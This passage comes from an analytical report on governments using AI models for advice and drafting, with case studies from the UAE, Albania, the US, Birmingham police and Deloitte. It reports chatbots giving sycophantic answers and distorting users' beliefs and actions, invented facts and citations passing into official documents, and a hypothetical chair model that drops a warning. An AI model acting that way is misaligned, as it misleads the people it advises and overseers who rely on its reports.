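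Official targets are much larger than anything these trials could establish. Horton (2025), in *UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot*, reports that the British government wants productivity savings of £45 billion a year across the public sector, with AI central to its plans. The British public sector employs about six million people. If each costs £50,000 a year and saves 26 minutes of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, the time saved is worth about £17 billion a year. Reaching even that figure would require nurses, teachers and soldiers to save as much time as office staff reported, and all of that time to turn into cash savings. The Copilot trial therefore can't support the target, although this rough calculation doesn't refute it, because the target may include savings from sources other than assistants like Copilot.

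Other forecasts come from people with an interest in the result. Political Quarterly quotes an estimate by the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, that AI could improve British public-sector productivity by £40 billion a year, or £200 billion over five years. The institute wrote *Governing in the Age of AI* (2024) jointly with Faculty, an AI company that could gain work if governments believed the report. The five-year total is five times the annual figure, so it allows no time for buying the systems, training staff or closing old offices. A government that took three years to reach the full saving in equal steps would save £160 billion over the five years, before paying for the systems, training and closures.

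### Laws made 70% faster

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates Cabinet approved an AI system to help plan and draft laws. The Government of Dubai Media Office said in *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* that the system would accelerate the legislative process "by up to 70 percent". This was the government's forecast for its own project, made when it approved the system. The announcement gives no method for the figure and no previous timescale for making a law, so outsiders can't use it to check the result.

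The figure is also ambiguous. If a law now takes ten months, a 70% cut in the time would reduce it to three months, while a 70% increase in speed would reduce it to about six. And because the forecast says "up to", a single law could fulfil it even if most others took as long as before.

A 70% cut would have to shorten more than the drafting. Suppose research and drafting take four of the ten months, and consultation, negotiation and approval take the other six. A system that researched and drafted instantly would save 40%. To save 70%, the government would also have to halve the six months in which people object to the draft and decide whether they want it. The announcement includes evaluation and enactment among the stages that AI will shorten. Some of that time may be unnecessary, but some of it is spent on checks that stop bad laws from passing.

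An audit could compare similar laws from before and after the change, recording how long each spent at every stage and counting how many needed correction within a few years. If the audit left out corrections, a government could report a saving even though later governments had to pay to fix the laws.

### Savings from better decisions

The best financial argument for model advice may be that it could prevent policy failures, rather than that it saves staff time. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, argues that policies usually fail because nobody asked the questions that would have exposed their flaws. Her main example is a 2014 reform of probation (the supervision of offenders outside prison) in England and Wales. The government gave much of the work to 21 private companies and paid them partly by how few offenders committed new crimes. But data on reoffending takes two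 years to arrive, and nobody could attribute the results to a particular company. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. Instead, the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost £467 million.

With losses on that scale, the price of the models is irrelevant. A £3 committee would pay for itself if it had a one in 150 million chance of preventing the early termination. Even a month of checking by a large team would be cheap compared with the loss. As with the bus route, higher stakes justify spending more on checking, which conflicts with the promise of saving staff time.

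Gilbert also describes how poor the human alternative can be. She recalls policies that "four blokes from the same school" wrote overnight in Downing Street, for announcement the next morning. A committee of models could improve on that without matching a panel of experts. In another of her examples, the Ministry of Justice told prison staff in 2022 to stop calling prisoners "residents", apparently without consulting decades of research on how labels affect the way others treat offenders. She accepts that no clean study shows that the word reduces reoffending. Still, models can find that research and its limits cheaply, and nobody would have paid an expert committee to do so for a change of wording.

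The probation reform is harder to blame on a lack of advice. Probation staff objected to it, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned in 2016 that the payment model couldn't work. The government went ahead without a pilot. A committee of models might have given the same warning earlier, but ministers who had overruled the people running the service could have ignored that warning too. To estimate the saving from better advice, a government would need to know how often the advice is right and how often it changes a decision.

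Some people in government still doubt the whole programme. Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* (2026) asks whether AI there is truly exciting or "a solution looking for a problem". One way to find out for policy advice would be to give a committee of models to a random half of the departmental teams about to make decisions, then record which plans changed and what the plans later cost. Large failures like the probation reform are rare, so such a trial would need many decisions and several years to detect the savings that matter most.

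## Records and surveys of how officials and the public use models

The Copilot trials lasted a few months and covered staff who had a licence. To learn how people use models outside such trials, researchers rely on chat logs, surveys and official records, each of which is incomplete.

Suppose a councillor decides on Monday to close a bus route, asks a chatbot about it on Tuesday and votes to close it on Thursday. The chatbot's log contains her question and the answer, but not her vote or her earlier decision. A survey could ask about both, but councillors may forget, or may not want voters to know that a chatbot swayed them. Residents can use freedom-of-information law to request documents that a public body holds, but they will probably get nothing if the councillor used her own phone and nobody kept a copy.

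### What people ask for

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. A year earlier, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues had studied more than a million ChatGPT conversations for the company, using software to classify the messages. They counted 49% of messages as "asking", 40% as "doing", such as drafting an email, and 11% as "expressing". "Asking" covers requests for both information and advice, such as when a bus leaves or whether to end a marriage. The share of messages that seek help with a decision must therefore be smaller than 49%, unless many "doing" requests also involve a decision, as a request for a resignation letter might.

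Outsiders can't see what makes up each category in a company's totals, so some researchers ask users for their chat histories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same main title, collected 202,590 conversations from paid donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Two thirds of the donors were men, most were young, and all did small paid jobs online. People who had asked about a debt or an affair had a good reason not to take part. Chat histories also leave out the AI summaries that people read in search engines and messaging apps, often without having asked for advice.

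*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) sorted participants' conversations by the role they gave the chatbot. Those who treated it as an assistant mostly wanted tasks done. Email drafting and language work such as translation each made up about 11% of these conversations. Those who treated it as an adviser asked about health, money, politics, history and faulty equipment. Fewer treated it as a companion, though their number was growing, and they often talked about their mental health. The study raises the question of whether people trust advice about their health or savings as readily as advice about cooking, which conversation logs can't answer. In the British trial of personal advice, most people said they had followed even high-stakes advice, which suggests that many do.

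In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of 121 participants said they asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% said they never did. These figures shouldn't be generalised to the whole population, because the participants were unusually frequent users, with 87% using chatbots for some purpose at least a few times a week.

Interviews cover far fewer people but can show what a person wanted from the answer. *Beyond Tools* (2025) interviewed heavy users, one of whom was new to academic life and had asked ChatGPT what to wear to a conference. In a log, this would look like a request for information, but she wanted to wear jeans and was hoping for approval. Other participants used models to limit their shopping or to get advice on relationships without the embarrassment of asking a friend. When a user has already decided, a sycophantic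 answer removes a chance to reconsider, and a log would not show that loss.

Nearly all this evidence concerns people who consult one model rather than a committee. OpenAI can't tell from its logs whether someone who asked ChatGPT a question then put it to Claude and Gemini too. Nobody yet has good figures on how many people compare different models' answers, or on what they do when the answers differ.

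### Users who hand over their judgement

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closest to measuring how much people delegate their judgement in private life. The researchers used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for three kinds of harm, which they call disempowerment. A user may come to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that isn't really their own, or act against their own values.

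If a man tells a model that his sister is plotting against him and the model agrees without evidence, this could distort his view of reality. If he asks whether she is a bad person and accepts the answer, the model has made a moral judgement for him. If he then asks for a message ending all contact and sends it unchanged, the model has also shaped what he did.

The study separates the potential for harm from signs that it occurred. The most common severe potential was for distorting the user's view of reality, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers found signs that such a distortion had happened in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of a distorted action in 0.018%. They found no conversation in which a user had visibly adopted the model's values, though people rarely say when they have done this.

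These rates are low, but they add up to many conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the study estimates that about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort reality. By the same arithmetic, about 18,000 would contain signs of a distorted action.

Rates also varied widely by subject. Software development made up about 40% of use and carried very little risk. If all the severe cases of reality distortion came from the other 60%, the rate there would be about one in 800. Rates were highest in personal subjects such as relationships and lifestyle, where people most often want advice about what to do.

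Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. This fits the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people trusted the sycophantic model more. But the ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and those users were probably reacting to how the conversation felt, before they knew its consequences.

This search would miss much delegation. An officer who asks for a recommendation on the bus route and pastes it unread into a report has handed over her judgement completely, yet her conversation looks like routine office work. Someone who picks a pension because a model recommended it has also delegated the choice, but the study wouldn't count it if the pension suited them. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often people let a model decide for them, and better evidence of how often the result looks harmful in the text of the conversation.

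### What officials disclose

Governments know less about their own use, or at least disclose less. AlgorithmWatch asked German ministries for the prompts that senior ministers had written in their official roles. The Digital Ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots as minister. But Wildberger had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often used chatbots, especially Claude, for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He would ask for two or three more ideas, think about them and try again, usually four or five times.

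Both statements can be true if the ministry regards this as private use. AlgorithmWatch objects that the minister's thoughts shape what his ministry does, so it is hard to see how organising them could fall outside his job. The Research Ministry gave a similar answer about its own minister, and the Chancellery missed its deadline to reply.

In Britain, the magazine New Scientist obtained the seven ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. He had asked, for instance, which podcasts to appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for broader lists as "vexatious", so outsiders cannot tell whether Kyle's prompts were typical.

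Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026) reproduces an exchange from April 2026 in which the ministry was asked whether it had used AI to help draft policy or legislation in the past year. The minister, Luke Pollard, replied that officials "may use" approved tools for this and remain responsible for the result, but he didn't say whether they had used them.

In November 2026, Thomas reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that a freedom-of-information request had revealed the Ministry of Defence's lack of central tracking, and that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify what a model produces. Some staff may check carefully, but without a record of which documents a model helped to write, the ministry can't compare the error rates of those documents with the rest. If a model turns out to have a fault, nobody can trace the policies it affected.

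Some information about how officials use models is kept secret. During Britain's Strategic Defence Review, officials used an AI program to help analyse the submissions. Army Technology's *AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed* reports that the review's secretariat refused to name the program, saying this could harm strategy and military capability. That may be a fair reason to hide the name from an enemy, but the refusal also prevented the people who had sent submissions from finding out which program had helped analyse them.

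Narrow questions about products get more definite answers. UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) flatly denies that the department uses open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from Chinese developers. When asked for a list of approved tools, the New Zealand Ministry of Defence named only Microsoft Copilot Chat. Such answers help identify which models may be advising officials, but not which decisions those models influenced.

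*Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026) reports that Irish civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to the media or to TDs, the members of the lower house of parliament. The rule protects an exchange in which ministers account for their actions. The departments' denials establish only what the rule is. Finding out how well staff follow it would require inspecting drafts.

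Registers and published statements are more systematic, but they mostly describe tools. ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* tracks the statements that Australian agencies must publish. It had found statements from 112 of the 126 agencies on its list, and 11 of the others were exempt. It also measures how much of each statement is copied from a template. One agency's statement had no original wording. A copied statement can be accurate, but readers learn little about the agency from it.

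The British register's entry for *Redbox*, DSIT's chatbot for civil servants, lists tasks such as summarising documents and turning rough notes into sentences, and puts the number of users at over 2,000. AlgorithmWatch reports that by summer 2025 Redbox had more than 6,000 users, who sent 30,000 messages a week, or about five each. By October the government was closing it down. Users could switch between models, so an official could have asked two of them the same question, but neither the entry nor the message count shows whether anyone did.

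Surveys could fill some of these gaps, particularly for staff who use chatbots without permission, because official systems don't record that use. Bright, Enock and colleagues surveyed 938 British public service professionals in a study published in 2024. They found that 22% used generative AI and that only 32% thought their workplace had clear guidance on it. The respondents worked in health, education, social work and the emergency services, and adoption has grown a great deal since. The newer surveys in the Copilot trials covered civil servants but concentrated on the time they saved. A survey about advice would be more useful if it asked officials to recall the last recommendation they got from a model, what they checked and whether they changed anything. It would have to be anonymous, because few people would admit to their employer that they hadn't checked a recommendation.

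### Dependence on a few suppliers

Records of purchases are better than records of use, and they show that government offices often share suppliers. Computer Weekly reported that ten of eleven AI tools in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government, run on US companies' models. The Next Web (2026), also drawing on Computer Weekly, reports that 95% of British public bodies spent money in 2023/24 on cloud computing from the few companies that run it on a huge scale. These companies and their resellers received £9.9 billion of the £17.7 billion that public bodies spent with major technology suppliers. *Rewiring the state* (2026), by Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, calls the government "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few large providers.

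Shared suppliers make advisers less independent. If departments spread their tools evenly over three companies' models, two officials who chose their tools separately would still rely on the same company a third of the time. A manager who checks an officer's advice with a different product may be using the same model under another name. Buying from more companies would only partly help, because different companies' models also make many of the same mistakes.

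The government also regulates some of the companies it buys from. News Sniffer's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears*, an archived copy of a 2025 Guardian article, quotes a critic who argues that ministers can't regulate these companies effectively while building them into the government's "inner workings". The critic also proposes a public record of the mistakes made by Humphrey, the government's set of AI tools. Such a record would let officials see whether two tools fail on the same kinds of question, whoever supplied the models.

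A government that depends on foreign models can also lose access to their advice. In summer 2026 the United States temporarily limited access to the newest models from Anthropic and then OpenAI. Information Matters' newsletter *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026) reports that the limits on GPT-5.6 lasted twelve days and that British access resumed when the US government allowed it. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that a parliamentary committee cited both cases as evidence that Britain may not be able to rely on its allies for important technology. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) notes that British policy had long assumed that Britain could.

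Twelve days without the latest model would hardly matter to a town that already had an older one. A longer restriction on models in daily use would be serious, especially if the town had not kept its own transport expertise. Ordinary business decisions can also take away a model in daily use. Redbox closed partly because Microsoft had made Copilot Chat free to many departments.

A committee offers some protection here, since four models can still give advice if the fifth becomes unavailable. But if all five come from American companies, one US government order could remove them all, and if they run on the same cloud, one technical failure could do the same. Losing a model may also change the recommendation, so the town would need to know which models were on the committee each time before comparing this year's advice with last year's.

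A government gets more security from holding a copy of a model's weights than from choosing a supplier by its nationality. Switzerland's GovGPT runs on Llama, from the American company Meta, but a government with its own copy and computers can keep using the model after the supplier withdraws it. It then has to maintain the system itself, and the model's knowledge goes further out of date every month.

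## Cases of governments using model advisers

Most governments publish little about how officials use models, but a few have announced model advisers as flagship projects. The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026. According to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, the system would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. It would analyse their decisions immediately and give technical advice.

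### Thirty-two advisers to the Cabinet

On 2 September 2026 the UAE Cabinet launched the Cabinet AI Advisor. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes 32 specialised AI advisers that examine the policies, laws and programmes brought before the Cabinet. They estimate each item's financial, economic, social and environmental effects, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and make recommendations from an approved set of sources. The system also works with ministers around the clock to follow up on decisions.

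Ministers therefore receive the advice but officially still make the decisions. Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026) quotes members of a national programme for experts, who expect the system to support ministers without replacing them. One of them, Yasser Al Shehhi, points out that a transport policy can affect the economy, infrastructure and society as a whole, and that AI can help to connect these effects. Another, Sultan Al Raisi, wants the system to come with clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability. A third, Mohammed Al Ketbi, expects that AI will later track whether decisions achieve their aims. This could be useful, but a system's assessment of a policy it recommended is not independent.

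At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved what the government's announcement calls "a system to issue Cabinet decisions", supported by the Cabinet AI Advisor and by agentic AI (models that carry out multi-step tasks). This system could go further than giving advice. Its stated purpose is continuity and speed.

The phrase has at least three possible meanings. The software might write up decisions that ministers have already made and send them to the right departments. It might collect ministers' approvals between meetings, which would fit Sheikh Mohammed's remark that the government's decisions "are continuous". Or it might issue routine decisions that no minister has read. The announcement places the system "within a governed framework" but doesn't describe the framework, so outsiders can't tell which of these the Cabinet approved. The approval also doesn't show that the system has issued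 any decisions.

It is also unclear whether the 32 advisers form a committee. If each covers its own subject, they are more like the departments of a ministry, and the others cannot outvote an adviser's mistake. If each adviser independently had a 5% chance of making a serious error in its part of a report, the chance of at least one such error in the report would be 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. Adding specialists would cover more subjects but also give ministers more to check.

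Ministers have little time to check the adviser's work. At the September meeting where it launched the adviser, the cabinet also approved rules for driverless vehicles, an ecotourism policy, and the negotiation and signing of 70 international agreements and memoranda. Discussing each of those 70 for five minutes would take nearly six hours. Staff must do most of the checking in any cabinet, with or without AI, so the quality of this system depends heavily on officials whom the announcement doesn't mention.

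The government has not disclosed which models the system uses, how it resolves disagreements between advisers or how often ministers reject its advice. It has published no outside evaluation either. Cabinet papers are confidential for good reasons, but the government could publish a yearly count of recommendations made, changed and rejected without revealing their contents.

News coverage has added little. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) largely repeats the official description. Middle East AI News, a newsletter written with the help of AI, presents the government's forecast of up to 70% faster lawmaking as a result already achieved.

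The UAE government is expanding its use of AI. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* reports a target of using agentic AI across half of government sectors within two years. On 25 November 2026 the Cabinet presented a platform called FedAI, which The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) links to a plan to use AI across government services. Publishing the Cabinet adviser's results first would give the government a better basis for deciding how fast to expand.

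### An assistant in the meeting

The Executive Council of the emirate of Abu Dhabi first used an AI meeting assistant in September 2026. Al Bayan's *خالد بن محمد بن زايد يترأس أول اجتماع لـ"تنفيذي أبوظبي"* (2026) gives more detail about this system than the federal government has given about its own. Before a meeting, the assistant analyses the proposals and summarises every agenda item. During the meeting, it supplies summaries and questions, helps members check facts and can suggest recommendations. Afterwards, it writes the minutes and a list of actions. It links its output to the original documents so that members can check figures.

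The crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, chaired the meeting and made the decisions. He approved a plan to expand a nursery project from 3,000 to 12,000 places by 2029, and launched a reproductive health programme to raise the success rate of IVF to 80% by 2030. That target is far above what clinics usually achieve in a single attempt, so a good adviser would ask how the programme defines success. The published account doesn't record whether the assistant asked this or any other question, or whether its advice changed a decision.

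The summaries may influence members more than the recommendations do, because a missing risk is harder to notice than bad advice. The links help people check what the summary contains, but are less useful for finding what it left out.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot called Diella as a minister and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant that guided people through e-Albania, the government's website for public services. It runs on OpenAI models supplied through Microsoft.

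Diella's title of minister carried no legal power. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's decree appointing the Cabinet didn't list Diella and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". The constitution requires ministers to be people. A month later, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real role in decisions. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) still described it as a chatbot five months after the appointment. By then the actor Anila Bisha was suing the government for using her face and voice for a minister, when she had agreed only to a website assistant. The government rejects the claim.

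Charter 97 (2026), a Belarusian news site, reports that experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. This is hard to reconcile with the other reports, because a chatbot that guides people to a form can't make contract awards more impartial. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) noted that the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

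The role may now be growing. On 17 November 2026 the government launched a centralised procurement system. Kalemi's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reports that "Minister Diella" presented it, and Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reports that a second assistant, Gjoni, will soon join it. Rama describes Diella as helping businesses in *Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026), but as overseeing the process in 24 Orë's *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara, Rama* (2026). Neither task involves choosing the winning bid, but 24 Orë's *Rama* (2026) reports that he wants procurement to be done entirely through AI.

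Less than two months earlier, Rama had told the United Nations that no algorithm inherits constitutional responsibility. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports his view that every decision affecting the public must have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be called to answer. The two positions are compatible if a named official approves each award. But if the official signs whatever the software recommends, the person answerable to the public has not exercised any judgement.

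Much corruption in public contracting would continue even if software scored every bid fairly. Suppose a town invites bids to run a minibus, and an officer adds a requirement that the company must have a depot within two miles, knowing that only a friend's company has one. The software correctly rejects every other bidder. Officials can also leak information before the tender or overlook poor service afterwards. To prevent such abuses, the government would have to monitor the people who write the requirements and manage the contracts.

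IntelliNews reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The investigation is continuing, and the contract for Diella isn't among the tenders in question. Still, people who run a system can change its instructions or data, so an anti-corruption system needs auditors from outside the agency that maintains it.

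### American regulations

In the United States, officials have used models to choose which regulations to repeal and to write new ones. *AI in Government*, a September 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, describes the "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" built by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk first led. DOGE intended to use the tool to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules.

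The target was set before the tool read any rules, so the tool had to find about 100,000 to repeal, whether or not that many deserved repeal. Schneier and Sanders accept that models are well suited to finding outdated or duplicated rules, a job that people did in Ireland without an ideological aim. They object that the American project had a partisan purpose and little transparency, and that a model used for such a purpose can't provide neutral analysis.

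Spending an hour reviewing each of 100,000 proposed repeals would occupy 56 people for a year. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the housing department had already used the tool on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. The size of the team isn't public, but one lawyer working alone would have had about four minutes per section, and a team of ten about 45. An employee told the newspaper that the tool had misread the law in several places, so someone caught at least some errors, though nobody outside the department can say what share.

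The Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that officials had watched Gemini produce a draft rule in minutes in a demonstration, and that the department's top lawyer wanted rules that were "good enough" instead of perfect. Staff would still check the drafts, but a department that wants many more rules from the same number of people gives each rule less scrutiny, unless staff use the time saved on writing to check the drafts.

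Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, proposes treating a model like a junior employee whose work a manager must review. An agency should produce no more model text than its staff can properly examine, and more senior people should review work that could do more harm. Reviewers should also receive the prompts so they can see whether someone asked a leading question.

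Ascher would rule out tasks that take as long to check as to do. A lawyer can easily confirm that a draft rule is consistent with one court case, but confirming that it is consistent with every relevant case means repeating the research. Public comments raise the same problem. If 600 residents write about the bus, an officer can check the summary of one letter in a minute, but must read all 600 to be sure that the model didn't miss an objection. Ascher suggests testing models on comments from past rules, which staff have already analysed. This would measure how often a model misses something, but staff still wouldn't know what it had missed in a new set of comments.

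He also recommends asking a model the same question more than once. This exposes unstable answers, but it is a weak test of whether an answer is true, because copies of one model usually share their mistakes.

### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group recommended barring supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa. The group, which includes the city council and the emergency services, advises on safety at large events. It relied on a West Midlands Police report that classified the match as high risk. The report's evidence included an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that never took place. Microsoft Copilot had generated the false claim, and someone in the force had copied it into the evidence.

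Whoever asked Copilot could have caught the error by checking either club's fixture list. The colleagues who compiled the report could have asked where the information came from, or called the Metropolitan Police, which would have policed any match at West Ham's stadium in London. Members of the advisory group could also have caught it, but they had less reason to doubt the claim. They depended on the police for intelligence, and nothing in the police document indicated that a chatbot had supplied part of it.

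The first attempts to trace the error failed. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told a committee of MPs that the force didn't use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. In January 2026, nearly three months after the ban, he wrote to correct this, explaining that he had only just learned that the force had used Copilot. With a note beside the claim recording the tool and the question, the force would have found the source in minutes.

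Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the case for the home secretary and found that the force had shown confirmation bias, looking for evidence to support a ban instead of basing its decision on the evidence. The force's report also contained errors that did not come from Copilot, including claims about disorder in Amsterdam that Dutch police disputed. The home secretary said that she had lost confidence in Guildford, who retired that week.

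The invented match may therefore have made no difference to the recommendation. A committee of models would probably have flagged it, but an officer who thinks a quick search is enough won't consult one. A committee also wouldn't have corrected a force that was looking for reasons to support its preferred answer.

### Reports with invented references

Invented sources have also appeared in reports that governments commissioned or wrote. Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, and published the report in mid-2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book she had never written, on a subject outside her field. He found other sources that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

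A corrected version disclosed that the work had involved GPT-4o, and Deloitte refunded part of the fee. The report's authors, Deloitte's reviewers and the department had all missed the errors, which an outside reader found. The original had about 140 references, so at two minutes each, any of the three could have checked in less than five hours that the sources existed. Checking that they supported the argument would have taken longer, but the first check would have been enough to reveal that one of the cited books did not exist.

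The department said the corrections didn't affect the report's findings or recommendations. This may be true, since the review also drew on documents and interviews. But in that case, the invented sources had never supported the recommendations and had only made the report look better researched.

In May 2025, the news site NOTUS found that the *Make America Healthy Again* report, by a US presidential commission on children's health, cited seven studies that didn't appear to exist. An epidemiologist named as the author of one said she hadn't written it. The White House blamed formatting problems and published a corrected version. The Washington Post found that some of the report's web addresses contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds to links, which is strong evidence that someone had used ChatGPT. Emailing each living author before publication would have exposed the false attribution.

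The origin of an error isn't always so clear. In September 2025 CBC reported that a plan for schools in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador contained at least 15 references to sources that journalists couldn't find. One was a film that appears only as a made-up example in a university's guide to citing sources. A model could easily have reproduced the example as a real film, but so could a careless person copying from the guide. Nobody has proved which happened. A government that records its use of models could show whether a model caused such an error.

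### Which cases the public hears about

Governments announce new systems, and journalists report scandals. Neither kind of story covers officials who ask a model for advice, check it and make a sensible decision, or those who follow bad advice without anyone noticing.

The number of scandals is therefore weak evidence of the error rate. Suppose governments use models in 10,000 reports a year, and outsiders expose ten with invented references. If outsiders checked a random 1% of the reports, probably about 1,000 of the 10,000 contain such references, but if they checked a random half, only about 20 do. In practice, outsiders concentrate on controversial reports, which makes the true figure even harder to estimate.

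The known failures, such as references to a book or a football match that doesn't exist, are also the easiest kind to prove. It is harder to show that a model's advice to close a bus route gave too little weight to hospital patients, and the person who took the advice may never suspect it. The known cases are better evidence of how an error gets past readers. In Birmingham and Australia, each reader could assume that someone earlier had checked, and no document recorded whether anyone had.

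To find out how often this happens, a government could pick a hundred of its own reports at random each year, check every source and publish the results, including those for sound reports. It could also test the model's recommendations by asking independent experts to judge a sample of the same cases without seeing its advice. The United Arab Emirates could start with the first hundred items its 32 advisers examined.

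## Who answers for the decision under law and official guidance

When each reader assumes someone earlier has checked the advice, it is also hard to tell who should answer for a mistake. Suppose a committee of five models recommends closing the bus route. An officer copies the recommendation into a report, her manager approves it and the councillors vote for it. That winter, eleven dialysis patients miss treatment because they can't reach the hospital. One model had warned of this, but the chair model left the warning out.

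### From the officer to the models

The models can't take responsibility for anything, and everyone else involved has an excuse. The officer used the tool the council gave her, the manager trusted the officer, and the councillors relied on a report from their own staff. The supplier's contract probably tells customers to check the output.

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, which is that so many officials contribute to a government's decision that it is hard to find one who is responsible for it. A committee of models adds to this problem, because the people who chose its members, wrote the chair model's instructions and listed the options also contributed to the decision.

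The law deals with part of the problem by holding the council responsible as a body. A court can cancel an unlawful closure without working out which employee was at fault, and the council can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software. But the council pays compensation out of residents' money, and a judgment against it doesn't oblige any particular person to explain what went wrong. The councillors can lose their seats, but only if voters find out how they reached the decision.

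Blame may instead fall on whoever was closest to the mistake. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the driver, and a human operator who takes the blame for a failure can similarly protect the reputation of the machine and its makers. In one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, much of the blame fell on the operators, although a light in the control room had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

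Whether the officer deserves the blame depends on what she could have found out. With thirty recommendations to clear in three hours, she had six minutes for the bus route. That is too little time to ring the hospital, so the fault lies mainly with whoever set her workload. If she had a free afternoon and access to all five answers, the fault is mainly hers. In the Birmingham case, checking a fixture list would have taken a minute.

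Federal agencies in the United States must also name someone who answers for the choice to use an AI system. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), requires an agency to assess a system's likely impact before using it for decisions with serious effects. A colleague who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. If someone had signed for the town's system in this way, residents could ask a senior person why the council bought a committee whose chair model can leave out a warning, instead of only being able to ask the officer why she missed the hospital.

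### When advice has become the decision

If officials follow advice almost automatically, European and British data protection law may treat the advice itself as the decision and give the person affected extra protection. This applies only to decisions about individuals. Closing a bus route is a decision about a service, so these rules almost certainly don't cover it, even if the council followed the committee's advice without question. They may cover what the town does next if that involves decisions about individual residents.

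Suppose the town offers free taxis to patients who can't reach the hospital without the bus. A dialysis patient applies and encloses a letter from her doctor. The committee recommends refusal because the patient's daughter has a car. An officer spends one minute reading the chair model's text and clicks "agree" without opening the letter, which says that the daughter works on treatment days.

The EU's test comes from *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency for the data behind her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

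Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them significantly. The Court held that producing SCHUFA's credit score was itself such a decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA could reply that it hadn't decided anything and the bank wouldn't know how the score was calculated. A town that buys recommendations from a company could know as little about how they were produced if it receives only the chair model's text, without the members' answers.

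Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a finding of fact about how the banks behaved. A court would therefore need to know how often the town's officers reject a recommendation. Frequent agreement doesn't prove that the officers are just following the committee, since a good committee and a good officer will often agree. But if each is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases and their errors are independent, they will agree on only 82%. Agreement on 98% would suggest that the officers are following the committee, unless most of the cases are easy.

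The judgment concerned two separate organisations, but if the town ran the committee itself, the dispute would be about whether the officer's click stops the refusal from being "solely" automated. The Court refused to let organisations avoid the rule by calling a score preparatory, so it probably wouldn't let them avoid it with a click either, but this case didn't settle the point.

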